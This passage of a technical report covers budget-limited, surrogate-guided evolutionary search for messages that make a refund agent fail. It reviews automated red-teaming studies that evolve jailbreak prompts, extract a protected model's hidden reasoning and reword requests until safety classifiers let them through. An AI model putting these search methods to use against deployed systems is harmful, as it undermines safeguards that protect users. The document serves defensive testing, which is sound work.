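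Eriksson and colleagues tested whether local surrogates predict better than a global one. On a robot-pushing task with 14 variables, they trained a separate GP on 200 points in each of 20 boxes, and one global GP on all 4,000 points. The local models predicted new results better in all 50 trials, with an average log loss of 1.174 compared with 1.284 (lower is better). One reason was that noise differed between regions, but the global model had to use a single noise level everywhere.

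TuRBO also searched well, reaching an average reward of about 9.4 on the robot task after 2,000 evaluations. An earlier study had reported a median of 8.3 for a rival method after 30,000. Most of the tests used 1,500 to 20,000 evaluations, but TuRBO also performed well on four mathematical functions with a budget of 500.

The main drawback is that the search can settle on a poor peak. With one box, TuRBO sometimes did this on a physics problem with 12 variables, and five boxes gave better results. However, *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) points out that the boxes share no information, which wastes evaluations, and reports no significant improvement from using several. The refund tester has too few runs for several separate surrogates, since each local model in the robot experiment had as many training points as the refund tester will have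 by the end of the search.

TuRBO's standard settings are also a poor fit for the refund search. According to *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023), the single-box version doubles the box after three successes and sets the failure limit from the number of variables and the batch size. With three features and batches of eight, the limit is one, so one batch without improvement would halve the box. With a yes-or-no judge, no message can beat a score of 1, so once a message has made the model fail, the box would shrink after every later batch. The tester should judge success by the retrained surrogate's predictions and wait for perhaps three unsuccessful generations before halving the box.

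Plain DE already takes smaller steps as its population converges, so a trust region adds less here than it does to a method that searches the whole space. It is most useful while some members of the population are still far apart, because their differences produce trials far from any tested message. For the refund agent's three features, requiring a minimum similarity to tested messages would probably be enough.

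### Penalties for unfamiliar messages

A softer limit lowers the prediction for an unfamiliar trial instead of forbidding it. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, build this into the surrogate's training. They start from designs in the data and take 50 small steps in whichever direction raises the prediction. The resulting points are likely to be ones that the model overrates. Training then minimises

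½ × mean squared error + α × (average prediction at those points − average prediction on the data)

The second part lowers predictions where the search is likely to go and raises them where the results are known. The model can still overestimate if α is too small, but too large an α keeps the search within the existing data. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically to keep the gap between the two averages below a fixed limit.

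The method was tested on seven design tasks, including proteins, robots and superconductors. Each method searched using a fixed set of past results, with no new evaluations allowed before it submitted its 128 best designs.

| Surrogate | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Conservative model | 0.985 |
| Ensemble, average prediction | 0.852 |
| Ensemble, lowest prediction | 0.829 |
| Single ordinary network | 0.750 |

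The advantage came mainly from tasks with many variables. On a task with DNA sequences of only eight letters, both ensembles scored about 0.98, while the conservative model scored 0.945. The four tasks with continuous variables also had between 3,200 and 25,009 past results to learn from.

A refund tester could get a similar effect by lowering each trial's prediction by half its distance to the nearest tested message. A trial with a prediction of 0.60 and a distance of 0.5 would drop to 0.35. It would then rank below a trial with a prediction of 0.45 and a distance of 0.1, which would drop to 0.40.

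Penalizing uncertain trials is the reverse of using an upper confidence bound, which gives them a bonus. The right choice depends on whether the search can correct an overestimate. The search in the design tasks could not, but in the refund search an overestimate leads to a $4 run whose score improves the surrogate. A penalty would save some of those runs but make missed failures more likely. The tester should therefore avoid it when choosing runs and keep it for steps that rely on predictions alone, such as letting an untested trial replace a parent.

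### Retraining on nearby or recent messages

Old scores from distant messages can mislead a surrogate that fits one pattern to all its data. Zim and Holeňa retrain their networks on the evaluated points closest to the centre of the current search rather than the most recent ones. They argue that distant points may be more misleading than old points near the optimum.

They keep up to 250 points and use all of them when they have fewer. Under that rule, the refund tester would never discard a score. A GP already gives distant messages little weight, although they still affect its length scales and noise estimate. Dropping them could remove the evidence that a region is safe, and the search might then spend tests exploring it again.

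Recent scores should get priority only if the agent or the judge has changed. If the developer updates the agent during the search, the tester can rerun a few old messages with middling scores. If the new scores clearly differ, the old data no longer describe the agent under test.

### When to stop using the surrogate

If the surrogate no longer ranks messages correctly, the tester can go back to unscreened DE. Zim and Holeňa use Kendall's rank correlation to decide how long their search may run on predictions alone. They evaluate one whole generation, compare the results with the surrogate's earlier predictions, and then set the number of generations that can follow without any evaluations:

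| Rank correlation | Generations without evaluations |
|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 4 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 1 |
| Below 0.45 | 0 |

They tested this on 24 noiseless functions with two to ten variables, using up to 250 evaluations per variable, and reported that it was competitive with other surrogate-assisted methods. They chose the thresholds for weak, moderate and strong agreement themselves.

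Those thresholds are too strict for noisy scores. In the earlier example of messages with true risks of 0.5 and 0.3, even perfect predictions would agree with only 70% of untied results from single runs. That is a rank correlation of 0.40 among untied pairs, so a perfect surrogate could fail the test. Zim and Holeňa also evaluate every candidate in the generation, while the refund tester mostly gets results for the messages with the highest predictions.

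The refund tester could instead check whether, over five generations, the average rank correlation is zero or less and the chosen messages score no better than the audits. If both are true, the tester makes one trial for each of eight randomly chosen parents and runs them all, which costs $32, the same as any other generation. The tester still stores the surrogate's predictions for these trials, which test its ranking more fairly because it didn't choose them. If the ranking looks better, screening can resume.

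This rule will sometimes switch off a useful surrogate, because five generations provide only 35 chosen messages and five audits. Such a mistake does little harm, since the unscreened scores still help train the surrogate. The tester can also reduce screening gradually. *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy* argues that a surrogate's influence, which depends on how many candidates it screens, should reflect its accuracy. In the refund search, the tester could make three trials per parent instead of ten when the ranking is doubtful.

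### Why conformal prediction is hard to use here

Conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction. A simple version works like this:

1. Train the surrogate on some of the tested messages and set the others aside for calibration.
2. Predict the scores of the calibration messages and sort the errors by size.
3. Add and subtract one of the larger errors from each new prediction. With 19 calibration messages, a 90% interval uses the 18th smallest error.

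If the 18th smallest calibration error is 0.30, a prediction of 0.45 gets an interval from 0.15 to 0.75. When the new message comes from the same source as the calibration messages, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among theirs. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. This guarantee holds even for a poor surrogate, though its intervals will be wide.

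The guarantee fails in the refund search because the tester chose the new message for its high prediction, so the message doesn't come from the same source as the calibration messages.

Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the errors. A message's weight is the probability that the search would propose it, divided by the probability that the original sampling would have produced it, so errors count for more on the kinds of message the search now favours. The new message has a weight too, and if it is too large, the interval has to cover every possible score. With 19 calibration messages that each have a weight of 1, this happens to a 90% interval when the new message's weight is above about 2.1. After several generations, the search may be many times more likely than the original sampling to produce the kinds of message it favours, so their weights could exceed this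 limit.

Using the method therefore requires knowing how the search chose its trials. In their protein experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues could calculate the selection probabilities exactly because they drew each new protein at random, using a fixed formula that gave proteins with higher predicted values a higher probability. The full version also requires calculating how those probabilities would have changed if the training data had been slightly different. Setting aside calibration data avoids that step but leaves fewer scores for training.

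The refund tester takes the trials with the highest predictions, so there is no ready formula for the probabilities. The tester could estimate them by simulating DE's random steps many times, which requires no runs. But the original sample must also have had some chance of producing every message the search can propose, which is hard to establish for free text.

The refund search also repeats the selection 20 times. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, call this multistep feedback covariate shift, because each choice depends on all the earlier results. They prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such sequence, but the general calculation must consider every possible order of the data, which is impossible for 200 scores. They also derive practical versions for particular kinds of search, and these kept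 their coverage in simulated protein design and active learning where standard methods lost it. The tester would still need the selection probabilities for every step.

Even a valid interval might be of little use to the refund tester, because it covers the score of one run rather than the message's true risk of failure. With a yes-or-no judge, an interval for a message that fails 30% of the time must include both 0 and 1 to reach 90% coverage. Conformal methods would suit a tester who has several hundred runs to spare for calibration and a judge that gives graded, fairly consistent scores.

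### Getting a valid estimate from an imperfect surrogate

A tester may also want to know how risky the messages are on average, including those that never ran. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that combines the surrogate's predictions with real scores and gives a valid estimate however inaccurate the surrogate is. Averaging only the scores of the messages chosen to run would exaggerate the risk, and averaging only the predictions would repeat the surrogate's errors.

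The method starts with a fixed pool of N items and a surrogate score for each. It picks items to evaluate at random, with higher probabilities for those where the surrogate seems most doubtful. Every remaining item keeps some minimum chance of selection. After each evaluation, the method calculates

(known scores + surrogate scores for the rest) / N + (new score − its surrogate score) / (N × q)

where q is the probability with which it picked the new item, and the known scores are those from earlier rounds. The first part fills the gaps with predictions, and the second corrects them.

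Suppose the pool has 200 messages with an average surrogate score of 0.05, and the first message picked had a selection probability of 0.01 and a surrogate score of 0.20. If its real score is 1, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.80/(200 × 0.01) = 0.45. If its real score is 0, the estimate is 0.05 − 0.20/(200 × 0.01) = −0.05. Each estimate is very rough, but the average over all possible picks is right. A message that is twice as likely to be picked gets half the correction, so the selection probability q cancels out in that average. The average correction therefore equals the real average score minus the predicted one, which is the surrogate's average error.

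The method then turns these estimates into a confidence interval that remains valid even if the tester checks it after every result and stops once it is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals lose their guarantee when used this way. In one simulation, an earlier method's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those from *CELEUS*.

On three standard language-model benchmarks, the method needed 54% to 62% fewer evaluations than an existing way of building such intervals, which samples uniformly and uses no surrogate. Much of that saving came from how the new method calculates its intervals. The surrogate and the targeted sampling together saved about 18% to 37%, compared with a version of the method without them. In a test of toxic text, the full method reached an interval 0.05 wide after 529 evaluations, 29% fewer than the roughly 746 that the existing method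 needed. The researchers chose one of the full method's settings after trying five options on the same data, so the toxicity result may somewhat overstate the saving.

The refund search can't use the whole method. The method requires a fixed pool and a fixed surrogate, but in every generation DE makes new trials and the tester retrains the surrogate. The theory also assumes that each item has one fixed score. The 529 evaluations are more than twice the refund tester's budget, and they estimate average risk, whereas the main aim is to find the worst message.

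The refund tester can still use the weighting for audit runs. Suppose 33 of the 193 rejected trials in each generation look doubtful, and the tester audits 10 of these and 10 of the other rejects. If two of the doubtful trials fail and none of the others do, the raw failure rate is 10%. But doubtful trials make up only 17% of the rejects, so the weighted estimate is 0.17 × 20%, or about 3.4%. *CELEUS* found a similar problem on its benchmarks, where unweighted estimates were consistently off by one or two percentage points.

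Targeted audits are more likely to find a missed failure if the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but they give less assurance about the other trials. With no failures in ten audits, the upper bound for those other trials is 26%, compared with 14% for 20 audits. Since the audits are meant to catch mistakes that the surrogate doesn't flag, the refund tester should probably keep choosing all of them at random.

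### Confirmation runs

By the end of the search, the tester has 200 scores, nearly all from messages that ran only once. If every message had a true risk of 0.15 and the judge gave only 0 or 1, about 30 of them would score 1 and look as if they always cause failure. The search selects for high scores, so a fair estimate of a message's risk has to come from fresh runs that played no part in choosing it.

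The tester first picks candidates by the retrained surrogate's predictions instead of the raw scores. The candidates should also differ from each other, or the tester may use all 40 confirmation runs on near-copies of one message. Each run then uses the exact text from the search.

The more candidates the tester confirms, the less precisely the runs measure each one's failure rate. The table assumes that every candidate fails in 60% of its fresh runs. The last column gives a lower bound on each candidate's true failure rate. The chance that any of these bounds is too high is at most 5%.

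| Candidates | Runs each | Failures each | Lower bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 46% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 36% |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 23% |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 9% |

These are Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are calculated directly from the probability of each possible number of failures. The calculation divides the 5% allowance equally among the candidates (a Bonferroni correction). Without this correction, a tester who checked eight messages would be more likely to be misled by a lucky result.

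In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the same two tools for a related problem. They search for instructions that make a language model block attacks, and want an upper bound on the share of attacks each set of instructions misses. In the simpler of their two methods, they write the instructions using one set of examples, calculate the bounds on a second and check the final choice on a third. Across four datasets, the instructions they selected consistently kept the share of missed attacks within the chosen limit.

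Four candidates with ten runs each is reasonable for the refund agent. Testing four allows for the chance that the top candidate was lucky, and with ten runs each, six failures would still show that a message fails at least 23% of the time. If the tester only needs to prove that a failure can happen again, one clear promise in a fresh run is enough.

Another option is to run eight candidates twice each, then run the best two 12 more times each. Seven failures in those 12 runs would give a lower bound of 28% on a candidate's failure rate. The first two runs can't count toward that bound because they helped to choose the candidate. This plan tests more candidates, but one that fails 60% of the time still has a 16% chance of producing no failures in its first two runs.

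If no candidate is confirmed, the tester may want to feed the confirmation results back into the search. Those runs then become ordinary training data, and any new candidate needs fresh runs. Jawad and colleagues' second method lets a search reuse its confirmation data, but it releases only limited information about each result and stops when the allowance runs out. A refund tester with 40 runs would find it simpler to hold back ten for a second attempt.

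Fresh runs remove the effect of luck but don't correct any consistent mistake by the judge, so the tester should read all 40 replies before reporting a failure rate.

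## What related searches have achieved, and a fair test of this one

The whole method has no published test, so the closest evidence comes from searches that use a surrogate without DE or evolve prompts without a surrogate. Their results suggest what each part might contribute. The strongest alternative now is to use neither and ask a capable language model what to try next.

### A surrogate without differential evolution

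*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used a Gaussian process (GP) to choose prompts from a large pool. The main target was BlenderBot-3B, a three-billion-parameter chatbot, and the goal was to find offensive exchanges. The GP uses each prompt's embedding to predict the score a classifier will give the exchange. Expected improvement then selects the next batch, with a penalty for prompts that resemble failures already found.

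Another version also edits prompts by replacing words, so the search can try prompts outside the pool, much as DE moves beyond its first sample. One GP predicts the highest score that editing a given prompt could produce, and another predicts the score of each edited prompt.

Lee and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per method and repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the percentage of queries that produced an offensive exchange.

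| Pool of prompts | Random choice | Most offensive prompts | GP | GP with prompt rating | GP with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

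The "most offensive prompts" method runs the prompts whose text a classifier rates most offensive, without using the target's responses. It still beat the plain GP on three of the five pools. Adding the classifier's rating to the GP's inputs made the GP at least as good as this method on every pool, but its lead was under one percentage point on three of them. A refund tester should therefore compare the surrogate with a simple guess based on the message alone, such as a language model's rating of how hard the customer is pushing for a refund.

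Editing made a much larger difference. The best competing method that wrote new prompts was a language model trained on prompts already known to cause failures. On the Bloom pool, it succeeded on only 12.0% of queries, even with the unfair advantage of using the target's responses to the whole pool of a million prompts.

The classifier read the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt might have raised the score whatever the chatbot said. Lee and colleagues partly answered this concern with a test that excluded offensive prompts. On the Bloom pool, a GP with editing and prompt ratings still succeeded on 15.6% of queries, compared with 5.4% for the best alternative and 0.6% for random choice.

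These results are good evidence that a GP can guide a search through text. But 20,000 queries would cost $80,000 at the refund agent's price, about 83 times the tester's budget. The GP also had thousands of scores to learn from, so its success is weak evidence that a surrogate could do the same with 40.

### Ranking candidates after running them

*FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that appears to use prescreening. The search builds on Rainbow Teaming, which fills a grid with the best prompt found for each combination of risk category and attack style. At each step, a language model writes several new prompts for one cell of the grid, and a scorer picks the best.

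However, FERRET's scorer ranks new prompts using the target's responses, so FERRET has to run every new prompt on the target first. With five new prompts, a step can use five runs to fill one cell. The ranking can therefore save time, but it can't reduce the number of runs.

Pala and colleagues tested Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B for 2,000 steps each. On Llama 2, 95% of the prompts in FERRET's final grid succeeded, compared with 49% for Rainbow Teaming. When they added a filter to Rainbow Teaming that discards prompts in the wrong risk category, its success rate rose to 89%. FERRET reached 90% in 299 minutes, 15.2% less time than filtered Rainbow Teaming.

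These figures come from Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. GPT-4 gave a different picture of the same searches on Llama 2.

| Search | Success according to Llama Guard 2 | Success according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with filter | 89% | 81% |
| FERRET, ranking by a trained reward model | 95% | 95% |
| FERRET, ranking by Llama Guard 2 | 100% | 78% |

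Llama Guard 2 counted a success only if the harmful response belonged to the intended category, while GPT-4 counted any unsafe response. FERRET's lead over plain Rainbow Teaming was 46 percentage points by Llama Guard 2's standard but only three by GPT-4's. On Llama 3, GPT-4's standard gave FERRET 89% and Rainbow Teaming 90%. Most of FERRET's advantage therefore came from producing failures in the intended category, which is useful for covering many risks but not for finding one.

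When the same judge guides a search and scores its results, its scores can disagree with another judge's, as the last row shows. Ranking by Llama Guard 2 produced a perfect score from Llama Guard 2 but the second-lowest score from GPT-4.

A tester who can make only a few runs could reverse FERRET's order by ranking the five new prompts first and sending only the best to the target. This would use a fifth of the runs, but the scorer would have to predict the result from the prompt alone. Pala and colleagues did not test that version.

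### Evolution without a surrogate

*How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, a search for toxic responses that comes much closer to the refund tester's budget. EvoTox starts with one question and asks a language model to rewrite it in five ways, each aimed at a different kind of toxicity. The target answers all five, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scores the answers. The best rewrite replaces the original if it scores at least as well. Ten generations take 50 tests, which would cost $200 at the refund agent's price.

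Corbo and colleagues repeated each search 100 times on four target models with 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared EvoTox with random questions from the same source, two standard sets of harmful requests and a collection of jailbreak templates. On targets whose token probabilities were available, they also compared it with AutoDAN, another evolutionary attack. A randomly chosen EvoTox search has more than a 90% chance of reaching a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen baseline search, counting a tie as half. Generating the rewrites added an average of 22% to 35% to the running time.

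A small evolutionary search without a surrogate can therefore beat simple baselines, at least when scores are graded and a language model writes the variations. It is less clear how much the evolution contributed, because the random baseline used existing questions without rewriting them. A search that made 50 toxic rewrites without selecting among them would be a better control.

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) evolved a population of prompts against Llama 3.1 8B. It started with 100 harmful questions and ran ten searches of 50 generations each, using 12 ways of changing a prompt. Replacing a few words was the most efficient. Asking a language model to fuse two prompts was much less efficient, because 56% of its attempts were invalid, compared with 5% when it replaced words with their opposites. Imitating DE's crossover in words could also produce many invalid prompts.

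Early versions of ToxSearch, which kept the population at a fixed size, quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses, so Shelar and Desell let the population grow and kept any prompt that scored close enough to the best. The refund search has a fixed population of 20 and could have the same problem, which is another reason to consider niches.

They also tested whether the prompts worked on other models. The 437 best prompts had an average toxicity score of 0.342 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.158 to 0.240 on six other models, a drop of 30% to 54%. Part of that drop may be due to luck, because the prompts were selected partly by their scores on Llama 3.1 but not by their scores on the other models.

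A few prompts still worked on the other models, with top scores of 0.40 to 0.54. A refund tester could therefore search on a cheap model first and use the best messages to start the search on the real agent, though they may not work there.

### A language model that reasons about what to try next

Anthropic's Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel. In each one, Claude sends a request to the target and uses the response to choose what to try next. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as splitting a request across several turns of a conversation.

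According to 智东西's report on Anthropic's announcement, one test tried to make a protected model reveal its hidden reasoning. Anvil found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. This comparison uses only one first success from each, and luck has a large effect on when a first success occurs. The full campaigns differed less in size, at about 132,000 requests for Anvil and 2.04 million for the experts, and the worst leaks they found were about equally severe.

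Comparing Anvil with Anthropic's previous best automated system is more informative because the two had similar attack budgets. Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, and the older system completed 75. But the older system had no tools for checking the safety classifier's scores, so some of Anvil's advantage may come from better feedback, which an outside tester would not have.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* supports another part of the news report, the claim about speed, but it gives no request counts and so doesn't support the claim about 435 requests. An update from October 2026 describes an unnamed automated red-teaming system that competed with people who had tried to earn rewards by getting past Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations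 and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks or months.

Even 435 runs would cost the refund tester $1,740, almost twice the budget. But Anvil's targets had strong safeguards, and an ordinary customer-service agent may be much easier to mislead.

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, October 2026) reports far fewer queries with a far smaller attacker, a language model with seven billion parameters. The model evolves a population of prompts, combining ideas from several parents and favouring strategies that have worked before. The method succeeded on all 36 target models. On the five models where Alotaibi and Ahmed counted queries, the median was 24 per harmful request, which would cost $96 at the refund agent's price.

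Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the same judge guided the search and decided whether it had succeeded, and that the search stopped as soon as the judge accepted a response. Under this rule, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can make a failed search look successful. The judge that Timm and colleagues checked wrongly accepted 2.3% of safe responses. At that rate, the chance of accepting at least one of 24 safe responses is 43%. At a false-alarm rate of 13%, it is 96%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also took the results for competing methods from other papers, which used different judges and budgets, so they present their results as a record of which models REPRO could break, not as a ranking.

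### Whether numerical search is still needed

A language model can learn much more from a reply than DE can. Suppose the agent refuses a refund but adds that it could make an exception for goods that arrived damaged. DE gets only a score, perhaps 0.2, while a language model can read that offer and write a message about damage. It can also use knowledge of how people persuade each other, which a surrogate trained on 40 scores lacks. 智东西 reports that Anvil usually succeeds more often when the Claude model behind it is more capable, so this advantage may grow as models improve.

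Evidence that language models use such feedback well is mixed. One part of REPRO sorts refusals into types and suggests a response to each, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no measurable benefit from it within the number of steps they tested. In EvoTox, giving the writing model the previous prompt's toxicity score made no significant difference. Adding both a history of earlier attempts and a score adjustment meant to encourage variety gave significantly worse results in 10 of 11 pairings of target and writing model. The exception used DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest writing model in the study, as both target and writing model. A current frontier model may handle a long history better still.

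Numerical search has a clearer role when the tester must explore a fixed set of features. In STELLAR's navigation tests, a surrogate could rank a large sample of the millions of possible combinations in seconds, and the tester could see which combinations the search had covered. A language model that writes freely may find a failure sooner, but its messages may fall outside the set the tester agreed to examine.

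A surrogate may also help when a language model keeps trying similar things. Anthropic sorted the strategies of Anvil and human testers into 54 groups. Both used 30 of them, and Anvil scored higher on 21 of those. Only people used another 18, and only Anvil used the other six. In the cybersecurity tests, more than 84% of Anvil's sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find wording that the classifier would let through. A surrogate trained on earlier attempts might predict which new wording is worth sending, although it can't supply a strategy that nobody has proposed.

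Whether screening is worthwhile also depends on the cost of a run. Suppose a language model reads 20,000 tokens of earlier messages and replies, then writes ten new messages using 3,000 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, this costs about $0.18. The surrogate then picks one of the ten to run. If a run costs $4, the total is $4.18, so screening needs to improve the results only slightly to be worth the cost. If a run costs $0.02, the same screening makes each test ten times as expensive, and the tester would probably do better to run all ten messages.

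Some testers may not be able to use a capable model as an attacker. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards for the model behind Anvil, they blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Such safeguards are a serious obstacle for an outside tester studying dangerous topics, but a refund complaint is unlikely to trigger them.

If the tester only wants to know whether the refund agent can fail, a language model that can write any message is the sensible first choice. Surrogate-assisted DE is easier to justify if the tester has already chosen the features and wants to find the riskiest combinations. A language model can also suggest the features for DE or write some of the trials that the surrogate ranks. No published result settles how much DE would add to such a combination.

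### A fair comparison

A useful experiment would give six methods the same agent, judge, features and message writer, and the same $960.

| Method | How it chooses what to run |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws feature values at random |
| DE alone | Runs every trial that DE makes |
| Surrogate with random trials | Ranks 200 random vectors and runs the top eight |
| Bayesian optimisation | Searches the whole space for the eight best values of the selection rule |
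| Surrogate with DE | Ranks 200 DE trials and runs the top eight |
| Language-model proposer | Reads the earlier messages, replies and scores, then chooses eight vectors |

The most important comparison is between the surrogate with DE and the surrogate with random trials. If both use the same surrogate and selection rule, any difference comes from how they make the trials. The difference between the surrogate with random trials and plain random sampling measures what the surrogate adds. A comparison with Bayesian optimisation tests whether staying near the current population helps. To keep this fair, every method that uses a surrogate should keep the same minimum distance between messages in a batch, instead of only DE having a limit of one trial per parent.

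The language-model proposer loses its main strength if it can only choose feature values, so the tester should add a version that writes its own messages. If this version finds many more failures, the encoding is probably limiting the other methods.

Methods should be compared at equal cost, so the $960 has to cover everything, including the proposer's tokens and any trials that a model writes but nobody runs. A proposer that makes one $0.15 call per batch would spend $3 over 20 batches, which is less than the price of one run. If a run cost $0.02, the same $3 would pay for 150 runs. The best method may change with the price of a run, so the tester should report results for several prices.

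**Equal tuning.** Each method has settings, such as DE's scale factor or the instructions for the proposer. The tester should choose them on a different agent, with about the same effort for each method, and then keep them fixed. Skye and Eam (2026) followed a similar rule in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, when they asked an AI agent to make another model safer. The agent could test its changes on 338 questions as often as it liked, but used another 337 only after choosing its final version.

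**A fair test needs many seeds.** A seed is the starting value for a program's random choices, so each new seed gives a fresh repetition of the search. Lee and colleagues used three repetitions, Shelar and Desell ten, and Corbo and colleagues 100. Suppose one method finds an average of four failures and another finds three, with a standard deviation of 1.5 for each. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 36 seeds per method. With five seeds per method, the averages would have to differ by about 2.7 failures for the same chance of detection.

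Within each seed, all six methods can start from the same 40 scored messages, which saves money and makes the comparison more precise. Each seed would then take 40 shared runs plus 200 for each method, or 1,240 runs. At $4 a run, 36 seeds would cost $178,560.

A recorded test would cost far less. The tester could give the refund policy to a small model that costs $0.02 per run, including judging, and write 1,000 messages that cover ten levels of each feature. Running each message 20 times would cost $400. Whenever a simulated search tried a message, it would draw one of that message's 20 stored scores at random instead of running the model, so the tester could repeat the searches thousands of times. The tester could also use the stored scores to estimate each message's risk with a standard error of at most 0.11.

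A recorded test has only one text for each set of feature values, so it leaves out the randomness of the message writer. The small model's weaknesses may also differ from the real agent's. The tester should therefore follow the recorded test with a few seeds on the real agent, perhaps comparing only the surrogate with DE and the surrogate with random trials. Five seeds would take 2,200 runs and cost $8,800, and could reveal only a large difference.

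A fair test should count the distinct failures that each method finds and the tester confirms. The share of search runs that fail is a poor measure, because a method could score highly by repeating one failure 100 times. Each method should nominate eight messages, and the tester should run each of them five more times. If at least two failures in those five runs confirm a message, one that fails half the time has an 81% chance of being confirmed, and one that fails 5% of the time has a 2% chance. This check is looser than the one for the refund tester's own results because the aim here is to count failures, not measure each one precisely.

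The tester should not rely on the judge used in the search to confirm failures, because FERRET's results changed so much under another judge. People should read the replies without knowing which method found them, and group the failures by why the agent gave in, using rules written in advance. Eight versions of the same complaint about a kettle would then count as one failure.

### Why the number of failures found is not a failure rate

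In tests on BlenderBot-3B with the same pool of prompts, random choice produced offensive exchanges 0.8% of the time, the GP 10.3% and the GP with editing 39.1%. The 0.8% estimates how often prompts from that pool cause a failure, while the other two figures mainly measure how well the search worked.

Even the result of random choice applies only to the pool it came from, and it ranged from 0.8% to 25.2% across the five pools. A failure rate always depends on which prompts people send and how often.

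Let f(x) be the chance that message x causes a failure. If p(x) is the share of real messages that are x, and q(x) is the share of search runs spent on x, then:

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) f(x)

share of search runs that fail = Σ q(x) f(x)

A search deliberately makes q large where it expects f to be large. Suppose the refund agent receives three kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Share of real messages | Share of search runs | Chance of failure |
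|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Urgent and vague | 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Misquotes the policy | 0.1% | 60% | 70% |

The agent fails on 0.37% of real messages and in 48% of search runs. If the developer stops all the failures caused by misquoting, 90% of the runs in a new search might use urgent, vague messages, and the agent might fail in 18% of all the runs. But its failure rate on real messages would fall only to 0.30%.

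Weighting each result by p(x)/q(x) would correct the difference if the tester knew both p and q, but q is as hard to calculate here as it is for conformal prediction. Weighting also can't account for failures among messages the search could not have chosen.

The 2026 work on rare events avoids this problem by fixing the distribution of prompts before the search begins. RareTrap, for example, estimates a probability that applies only to the prompts its own decoder produces. One such estimate took 3,700 runs, which would cost $14,800 with the refund agent.

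Sampling real messages would give the refund tester a relevant but imprecise failure rate. If the agent fails on 0.37% of messages, using all 240 runs on a random sample would produce 0.9 failures on average, with a 41% chance of none.

The search can still help estimate part of the failure rate. Suppose it shows that urgent, vague messages are risky. The tester can count how common they are in the shop's past messages, which requires no runs, and then test a random sample of 40 of them for $160. If they make up 1% of messages and eight of the 40 fail, they cause failures in about 0.2% of all conversations. With only 40 runs, the 95% interval is 0.09% to 0.36%. The agent's overall failure rate would be higher if other kinds of message also cause failures, including kinds the search never found.
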